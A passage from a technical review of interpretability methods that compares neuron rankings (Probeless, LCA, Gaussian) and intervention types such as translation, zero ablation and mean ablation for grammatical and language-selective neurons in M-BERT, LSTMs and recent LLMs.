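Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is the most effective ranking for interventions, which is a fair summary of the M-BERT results. For XLM-R, they say LCA and Probeless share the lead, and the two have the same average CLWV. They say Probeless does better in the single-language models. It wins more configurations there, but LCA has a very slightly higher average. LCA wins by a wide margin in two French tense configurations, reaching 36% and 31% compared with 13% for Probeless. The clearest advantage of Probeless in all three groups is that it needs about a third fewer neurons than LCA.

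Results for the same language and attribute at different layers are not independent, as in the tests with probes. Averaged over layers, Probeless beats LCA in 7 of 8 combinations of language and attribute for M-BERT and in 5 of 8 for each of the other groups. If the two methods were equally good, a split of at least 7 to 1 in either direction would happen about 7% of the time.

The best ranking depends partly on the attribute. LCA gives the best results for English tense in all nine configurations, and at layer 7 of XLM-R it reaches 34%, compared with 9% for Probeless. But for French number at layer 12 of M-BERT, Probeless reaches 33%, compared with 7% for LCA. Some attributes are hard to change with any ranking. For English number, CLWV never exceeds 17% in M-BERT or 8% in XLM-R.

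Gaussian ranking comes last in all three groups on average, although it did well in the tests with probes. Antverg and Belinkov see this as further evidence that those earlier results owed more to the Gaussian probe than to the ranking. Redundancy among neurons may also explain the difference. Gaussian ranking selects neurons greedily, so it places only one of two identical neurons near the top, while Probeless ranks them side by side. If the next layer adds the two together, moving one has half the effect of moving both. Near-copies therefore help in an intervention but add little to a small probe, so Gaussian ranking could be good at choosing neurons for probes and still do poorly in interventions.

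The saturation rule may also disadvantage rankings that start slowly. For Spanish tense at layer 2 of XLM-R, Gaussian ranking supposedly saturates at 0 neurons, with a CLWV of 0%. The first neurons probably had no effect, and the rule treats this lack of early change the same as a curve that has reached its peak.

### Does the test favour Probeless?

Fan and colleagues argued that testing with a probe favours rankings that come from probes. A similar objection applies to translation, because it moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference.

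For an attribute with two values, the total distance that translation moves the top k neurons is

Σ α(r) |Δμ(n_r)|, summed over ranks r = 1 to k

where n_r is the neuron at rank r and Δμ is the difference between its two averages. The coefficients α(r) get smaller down the list, so the sum is largest when the neurons with the largest differences come first. That order is the Probeless ranking. For every k and every β, no other ranking can move the vector further.

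The effect on the output also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to each neuron. Suppose they respond equally to neurons 5 and 9, whose averages differ by 2 and 0.5, respectively. At the same rank, translation has four times as much effect through neuron 5 because it moves that neuron four times as far. A ranking that put neuron 9 first would look worse even though the model is equally sensitive to both neurons.

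This bias would produce several of the observed results. Larger steps would let Probeless reach saturation with fewer neurons. They would also cause more errors of every kind, and Antverg and Belinkov found that Probeless had a significantly higher error rate than the other two rankings in M-BERT. The reversed Probeless ranking is almost certain to fail, because its top neurons have nearly equal averages, so translation hardly changes them.

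There are two good replies to the objection. First, moving activations a long way isn't enough to produce a high CLWV. Pushing neurons unrelated to gender should turn a Spanish adjective into a different word or nonsense, not into its feminine form. Second, the difference between averages is part of what it means for a model to use a neuron. If a neuron's activation is nearly the same for present and past, it usually can't carry much information about tense to the later layers, however sensitive they are to it. A step of exactly one mean difference reproduces the typical change in activation when the tense changes, so doing well under such a step is some evidence in a ranking's favor.

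The second reply doesn't justify multiplying the difference by up to 8, or giving the largest multipliers to the neurons at the top of the list. Those choices enlarge Probeless's advantage beyond anything that occurs in real text. The bias clearly doesn't determine every result, since LCA does better for English tense throughout, but it could easily account for an average lead of 4 points in M-BERT.

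Antverg and Belinkov present the test as a comparison of rankings alone, without a probe, and do not discuss this advantage. Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022) do not discuss it either in *IDANI*, where they used the same step for a practical purpose. They trained BERT to classify text from one domain, such as airline reviews, and tested it on another, such as DVD reviews. They ranked neurons by how well they distinguish the two domains, then shifted the values of the top neurons in each test example towards their averages for the training domain.

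With β at 8 and 50 neurons, Probeless and LCA each improved the results by an average of 0.25 points over 52 pairs of domains. With the best β and number of neurons for each pair, Probeless gained 1.77 points and LCA 0.93, and Probeless did better in 47 of the 52 pairs. Giving each ranking its own best setting partly addresses the concern that a shared β might suit one better than the other. But Antverg and colleagues chose those settings using the test results, and the options included changing nothing, so the gains are biased upward. Because the step is the same as in the earlier study, the agreement between the two is not independent evidence for Probeless.

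### What a neutral step could look like

One simple option is to move every selected neuron toward the new value by the same number of its own standard deviations, so that neurons with large activations have no advantage. Another option is to keep the mean-difference step but rescale it so that each ranking moves the vector by the same total distance. If Probeless still had a higher CLWV, the size of its steps could not be the reason.

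A third option is to take the step from the model itself. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, change a model's vector so as to increase the margin

margin = score of the target word − score of the original word

For "The key ___ on the table", the original word is "is" and the target is "are". The method calculates how the margin changes with each coordinate, then moves the vector in the direction that increases the margin fastest. It needs neither a probe nor average activations. If the output scores are a linear function of the vector, as in the last layer of many models, this direction is d, the difference between the output weights for the two words. A step of length ε then increases the margin by ε‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

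Khorasani and colleagues change whole vectors and do not compare neuron rankings, but their formula extends to a subset of neurons. If only the neurons in a set S can change, the largest possible gain is ε‖d_S‖, where d_S keeps only the entries of d for those neurons. Comparing this gain across each ranking's top 50 neurons would show how sensitive the output is to each list for steps of equal length. For BERT, the formula would be only an approximation because the output layer is not linear.

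Because this step directly pushes the model towards the word "are", it can succeed by changing neurons that affect the choice of word but contain no information about number. It would be neutral between LCA, Gaussian ranking and Probeless, but would favor neurons ranked by causal effect.

### Side effects and the limits of the test

Even successful interventions change more than the attribute. In the Spanish gender example, 12 of the 49 percentage points of error, about a quarter, came from predictions with another lemma or some other unintended fault. Antverg and Belinkov found a larger gap between the error rate and CLWV for Probeless than for the other rankings. They take this to mean that Probeless also selects neurons that the model uses for other attributes, but its larger steps could also widen the gap.

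CLWV can also overstate control, because its definition only requires the value to change, not to become the one the researcher intended. This makes no difference for Spanish gender, which has two values, but an attempt to produce a past-tense verb would count as a success if the model predicted the future tense instead.

Another limit is that the words were left visible. A model that reproduces "makes" from its own vector may use different information from one that must choose between "makes" and "made" based on the rest of the sentence. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT with words visible and with words masked, and found that it often uses properties differently in the two settings. For example, deleting phrase-boundary information slightly improved word accuracy when the word was visible but lowered it by about 1 point when the word was masked. The translation results therefore apply to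 how the later layers use the tense or gender encoded in a word's vector, but not necessarily to how the model chooses a verb form when writing.

The intervention results also cover only English, Spanish and French, because Antverg and Belinkov needed spaCy to analyse the predicted words. They leave out languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where words can carry far more grammatical endings. Changing a Finnish noun's case, which has ten or more possible values, might be much harder than switching a Spanish adjective between two genders.

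### How much depends on the type of intervention

Recent work on larger models confirms that different ways of changing the same neurons can give very different results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that ablation by setting activations to zero uses an arbitrary value, which there is no reason to expect to be neutral for the model. Mean ablation instead replaces each activation with an average, but *GKnow* (2026), which studies gender neurons, notes that both methods can create combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

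Setting neurons to zero and setting them to their mean activation have similar effects in some models but not in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most responsive to grammar in several language models and compared the drops in accuracy from the two kinds of ablation. The correlation between the drops was at least 0.988 in five models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were close to zero in the five models but often not in GPT-2. An ablation test of M-BERT could therefore give different results with means instead of zeros if many of its neurons are not centred on zero.

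In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared more replacement values, including each neuron's most common activation, which they call its peak. With half the attention neurons in RoBERTa replaced, accuracy at predicting words fell from 73% to 53% with the peak, 51% with the mean, 49% with zero, and between 16% and 25% with activations from unrelated random inputs. The best replacement varied between models and with the share of neurons replaced. The neurons were chosen at random, so these differences come entirely from the replacement values.

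Unlike zeros or means, activations from a related input carry specific information that points to another answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested all three as replacements for the activations of language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on language tasks fell by 19.6 points with activations from an alternative version of the input, 8.5 points with zeros and 6.2 points with the mean. All three methods had little effect on tasks from other domains, so the choice of method changed the size of the effect but not the main conclusion. The pattern resembles the difference between translation and ablation in M-BERT, where evidence for a different value affects the output more than the loss of the original evidence.

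The type of intervention can determine whether the choice of neurons appears to matter. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged different random selections of units within a layer and measured how much the results varied. The standard deviation was about 24% of the average when units were zeroed but about 5% when noise was added, so with noise it hardly mattered which units were damaged. Two rankings that have the same effect under one intervention, as they did when Antverg and Belinkov zeroed neurons, may still differ under another.

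Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a way to score the interventions themselves. They worked with BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". After changing the number of the subject in the vector, they used separately trained probes to measure two things. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the subject's number. Selectivity is how little it changed the number of the other noun, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe. Reliability combines the two:

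reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

This is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for leaving everything else intact.

In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the vector towards the opposite grammatical number instead of deleting the information. It scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same three measures. In every layer, methods that switch a value were more reliable than methods that remove it, but none was reliable in all layers. Methods based on the gradient of a neural network probe did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

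These results support Antverg and Belinkov's decision to rely on translation, although Canby and colleagues changed whole vectors rather than selected neurons. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to removal. Complete removal should leave the probe unable to distinguish singular from plural, but the probe was never trained on such vectors, because every real subject is either singular or plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the gap.

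They also found a trade-off like the one in choosing β. As they made an intervention stronger, completeness rose until selectivity began to fall. A single strength for all rankings and layers will be too weak for some and too strong for others. The Khorasani method is more reliable than AlterRep on the same kind of sentences (0.87 compared with 0.77 in Llama 3 8B), but it does worse than other methods on some grammatical constructions. Repeating the comparison of neuron rankings with several steps and strengths would show whether Probeless's lead in M-BERT depends on the step that Antverg and Belinkov chose.

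## Ranking neurons by causal effect and comparing the lists

The tests on M-BERT used an intervention to check rankings built from activations. An intervention can also produce the ranking, by removing each neuron in turn and sorting the neurons by how much damage each removal does. Comparing this list with one built from activations shows whether the neurons that carry information about a property are also the ones the model depends on.

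### Two scores for the same neuron

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, computed both kinds of score for the same neurons. The causal score is the average drop in the log-probability of the right answer when neuron n is set to zero:

causal(n) = average of [log P(answer) − log P(answer with neuron n at zero)]

The information score doesn't involve the model's answer. It sorts the neuron's activations into eight bins with equal numbers of examples and measures how much the bin reveals about the label z:

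information(n) = H(z) − Σ P(b) H(z | b), summed over the bins b

H is again the uncertainty in bits. For two equally common tenses, a neuron scores 1 if every bin contains only one tense and 0 if every bin contains an even mixture. LCA, Gaussian ranking and Probeless are closer to the information score because they use activations and labels but not the model's output.

The two scores can disagree in either direction. A neuron may encode information that the model doesn't use. Conversely, a neuron with an activation of 3 for every word carries no information about tense, but setting it to zero can damage every prediction if later layers rely on that constant value.

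### Number units in an LSTM

The best-known causal ranking for a grammatical property comes from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which predates most of the comparisons covered so far. They gave a two-layer model with 1,300 units the start of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greet" or "greets". They then set each unit to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

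Removing either of two units had an unusually large effect. Without unit 776, accuracy for plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing. Without unit 988, accuracy for singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Each unit mattered only for singular or only for plural subjects, so the choice of test sentences affects the ranking. On a mixed set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

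When the verb came soon after the subject, as in "the boy greets", removing any single unit made little difference. Yet Lakretz and colleagues found that a linear decoder trained on all the units except 776 and 988 could identify the subject's number for several words after the subject. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that a decoder scores a random plural example as more plural than a random singular one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Around the second noun the AUC fell to zero, so the decoder was consistently wrong, because these units had switched to encoding the second noun's number.

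They identified ten such short-range units, partly by their output weights, which differed between singular and plural verbs. Each unit alone gave an AUC above 0.9 at the subject. Removing all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did, although the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. An information ranking computed at the subject would therefore place these ten units near the top, while a single-unit causal ranking would miss them.

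The same study also tested a list based on probe weights. The researchers trained a ridge regression to predict how deeply each word was embedded in the sentence's structure, then picked out the units with unusually large weights. Because correlations can distort weights, they removed these units as a group. Accuracy fell significantly in most of the tests with a noun between subject and verb, which supports the list as a whole but not each unit on it. The researchers could interpret the activity of only one of the units, 1150. Its activity stayed high from the subject to the verb, and it had strong connections to both number units.

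Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the work with 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt performance, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were removed, and every model reached chance before the fourth was removed. Gender was concentrated in nearly as few units, with accuracy close to chance after three were removed.

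Removing more of the plural units lowered accuracy below chance, because the models mostly predicted singular verbs. Without evidence for a plural, these models defaulted to the singular, so zero was not a neutral value.

### Grammar in larger models

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found some of the same patterns in transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, removing the plural features from the subject made the model produce singular verbs. Removing singular features had less effect, which suggests that the singular is a default in this model too. One feature affected the verb only when other words separated it from the subject, much like the long-range units in the LSTM. More features marked nouns as plural than affected the verb. Results were similar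 overall in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, from December 2025, covers many more grammatical phenomena, but it ranks units by their activations and uses ablation only as a test. The study tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences covering 67 phenomena. For each phenomenon, it took the absolute activation of every unit at the last token and compared the two kinds of sentence with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between averages by its standard error. It kept the 1% of units with the highest scores. This resembles a standardised version of Probeless, except that taking absolute values hides some differences. For example, a unit that averages 2 for grammatical sentences and −2 for ungrammatical ones can score zero.

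Subject–verb agreement, agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books"), and agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to shared 15% to 23% of their selected units on average. They shared only 6% to 8% with phenomena unrelated to agreement, compared with 1% expected by chance. However, the agreement units also shared 13% with units selected for responding to changes of vocabulary. The paper concludes that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. That seems too strong, because the lowest overlap between types of agreement is only 15%.

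Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average hides large differences between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. The comparison with random units also depends on the size of the list and the replacement value:

| Units replaced | Replacement | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units |
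|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The mean in the last row covers all units in all layers, so it may be far from the typical value of any particular unit. The mean is close to zero in five of the seven models, so the extra damage from random units probably comes mostly from GPT-2 and Gemma.

Stability was a poor guide to causal importance. Lists computed from two halves of the data shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, but phenomena with more stable lists did not show significantly larger ablation effects. The ablations also tested each list only on its own phenomenon, so they don't show that the units shared by two types of agreement are the ones that matter for both.

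Neurons that affect sentences in general can still have a large effect on grammar. For example, ablation changed parts of speech in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, but the ablated neurons may matter for any prediction, because a different next word often has a different part of speech. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tested for this problem by ablating features associated with grammatical errors. The effects were often similar for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the features were causally important but not specific to errors.

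### Both rankings on the same neurons

Kadir and colleagues' own experiment tests retrieval rather than grammar. The prompt contains a record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model has to copy one of them. They first searched for attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that were causally important for this task. They then used both scores to rank the neurons in those heads, where a neuron is one coordinate of a head's output.

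The two rankings had the same top neuron in one of five models. The table also shows how well a classifier could detect retrieval prompts from the top causal neuron alone.

| Model | Heads searched | Same top neuron? | AUC, top causal neuron | AUC, random neuron in the same head | AUC, top causal neuron on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | No, different head | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.285 |
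| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | No, same head | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | No, same head | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.463 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | No, same head | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.422 |

Qwen3-8B had only one head to choose from, so agreement between the rankings on the head was guaranteed. The neuron on which the rankings matched exactly in Qwen3.5-4B still wasn't a reliable detector. Its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.535 on network records from another source, mixed with trivia questions. Classifiers that used the complete heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971 in all five models.

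Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, so the two methods can pick different ones. This explanation is plausible for the three models where the rankings disagree but the top causal neuron is a good detector. It fits Qwen3-8B less well, because that model's top causal neuron is barely a better detector than a random one. There, many neurons may instead each carry a small part of the signal.

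The scores also measure different things in this experiment. The information score compares retrieval prompts with arithmetic questions that come without a record, so a neuron could score high by responding to the record or the wording of the question without helping to copy the answer. It also uses only the activation at the last token, whereas the causal score is computed by removing the neuron at every token. These differences would likely produce some disagreement even without redundancy. The published comparison covers only the top neuron, so the complete lists could be much more or much less similar than one match in five suggests.

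### Why removing one neuron can miss its work

Suppose neurons 7 and 8 each add 5 to the log-odds of the correct verb form, and nothing else contributes. The model gives the correct form a probability of 99.995%. Removing neuron 7 lowers the log-odds from 10 to 5, but the probability is still 99.3%, so the log-probability drops by only 0.007. Removing both neurons lowers the probability to 50% and the log-probability by 0.69, about 100 times as much. Each neuron looks unimportant when removed on its own because the other is enough for a confident answer. The information score can still be high for both.

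Starting from the damaged model gives the opposite result. With both neurons at zero, restoring either one raises the probability from 50% to 99.3%, so each gets a score of about 0.69. Redundant neurons score low on removal and high on restoration because removal tests whether a neuron is necessary when everything else is intact, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient when its partners are missing.

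Removing groups of neurons can reveal redundancy, as it did for the ten short-range units in the LSTM, but someone has to choose the groups. A greedy search that adds one neuron at a time to the removed group can miss redundant neurons. If neurons 7 and 8 can fully replace each other, removing either one alone has no effect at the first step, and the search may never remove both.

Kadir and colleagues ran a greedy search of this kind on attention heads. Removing the sets it found did about as much damage as removing those from their main method, yet the two methods shared only 3 to 5 heads in each model. Different sets of heads can therefore have similar effects, although the sets differ partly because the main method also used other selection criteria. The greedy search considered only the 30 heads whose individual removal did the most damage, so it could not find a head whose work others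 fully replaced. The researchers didn't test removing neurons jointly, which could separate the two explanations for their results. Removing redundant neurons should do little harm until few copies remain, while removing neurons that each carry a small part of the signal should cause a more gradual loss.

### Are language-selective neurons needed for the language?

Researchers have studied a similar question for neurons that respond differently to one language, such as Vietnamese, than to others. LAPE (Tang et al., 2024), a common method for finding these neurons, selects feed-forward neurons that have positive activations much more often for some languages than for others. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compares LAPE with a method that traces the model's output backwards and assigns each neuron a share of the responsibility for it, called the neuron's relevance.

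One experiment set the neurons selected by LAPE and by CRANE to zero in LLaMA2-7B and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Zeroing LAPE's neurons had little effect on accuracy in the target language, which changed by less than 0.1 points for English, fell by 0.6 for Chinese and rose by 1.1 for Vietnamese. Zeroing CRANE's neurons had a much larger effect in two of the languages, lowering accuracy by 11.0 points for English and 14.9 for Vietnamese.

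This shows that neurons can be selective for a language without being needed for it, at least by this test. It is weaker evidence that CRANE finds neurons specific to a language, because removing its Vietnamese neurons also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points, and removing its English neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 9.1. Removing its Chinese neurons lowered Chinese accuracy by only 1.6 points, less than the 3.1 points lost by removing random neurons. One reason may be that CRANE ranks neurons by the kurtosis of their relevance rather than by its average. Kurtosis is high when a few inputs produce extreme values, but it ignores scale, so a neuron with tiny relevance and occasional spikes can rank above one that always contributes a lot.

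The conclusion that selective neurons are unnecessary also depends on replacing their activations with zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons whose activations for one language overlap little with those for the others. It compares this overlap method with LAPE, replacing activations either with zero or with the neuron's average for the other languages. The table shows selected increases in prediction loss on text in the target language, where a larger increase means more damage.

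| Model and language | Zero, LAPE | Zero, overlap method | Average, LAPE | Average, overlap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Japanese | 0.981 | 0.409 | 0.928 | 2.106 |
| Qwen3-4B, Spanish | 0.821 | 0.595 | 0.997 | 1.519 |
| Qwen3-4B, French | 1.458 | 1.527 | 1.948 | 1.918 |

The more damaging method changed in the last three rows and stayed the same in the other 18 combinations of model and language. The English neurons show most clearly why the replacement value matters. In Llama, their average activation for English was only about half a standard deviation from zero, so zeroing them changed little. Their average for other languages was about 1.6 standard deviations from their English average. Replacing the English value with the average for other languages gave the later layers evidence for another language, much as translation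 did in M-BERT.

Replacing activations with the other languages' average may favour the overlap method, because that method selects the neurons whose activations differ most between languages. To check whether the size of the change alone explained the damage, the study shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but it doesn't settle the comparison with LAPE, because the study didn't shift the activations of LAPE's neurons by matched amounts.

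The two methods' lists also give some support to the idea that neurons found by both methods are better choices. In Llama, 989 neurons were on both lists. Replacing them with the other languages' average did almost as much damage to the target language as replacing the 1,983 found only by the overlap method, and did less damage to other languages. In SmolLM3, however, replacing the shared neurons did no more damage per neuron than replacing those found only by the overlap method.

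Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that the choice of score can change a conclusion about the model. They ranked neurons for Chinese and English by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. Zeroing the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, which had up to 72 billion parameters, but zeroing the top English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

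When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, the effect was significant in seven of nine models for Chinese and seven of nine for English. They describe the asymmetry as reversed, but equal counts show only that it disappeared. They say the difference arises because a neuron can be highly active for a language without affecting the prediction. Their causal score is an approximation that uses the effect of a very small change to estimate the effect of removing a neuron. Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that such estimates can fail for full-sized changes. The estimates also cannot show what happens when several redundant neurons are removed together.

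### What carries over to tense, number and gender

The mechanisms behind the disagreement are more likely to generalize to other properties than the measured rates of agreement. Redundancy can hide a neuron's effect whatever property it encodes, and replacing a neuron's activation with a value close to its normal one will always have little effect. But one match in five models for copying IP addresses can't be used to estimate how often the rankings would agree for tense. Language identity is also easier to detect than tense, since it affects nearly every word and often the script, while "makes" and "made" differ only in tense.

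The studies also use different units. Some examine LSTM cells, feed-forward neurons or the outputs of attention heads, whereas LCA, Gaussian ranking and Probeless usually rank the coordinates of a layer's output. Of the ablation studies on grammar, the one on syntactic agreement comes closest, but it did not rank units by causal effect.

A direct comparison for tense in M-BERT would need only 768 single-neuron removals per layer, but ranking the neurons meaningfully from the results would be harder. Antverg and Belinkov found that even setting hundreds of neurons to zero had little effect, so removing one would rarely change a prediction. Log-probabilities can reveal smaller effects, but the differences between many neurons might be smaller than the sampling error. Translating single neurons towards another tense, or restoring them after removing a larger group, would probably show clearer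 differences between them.
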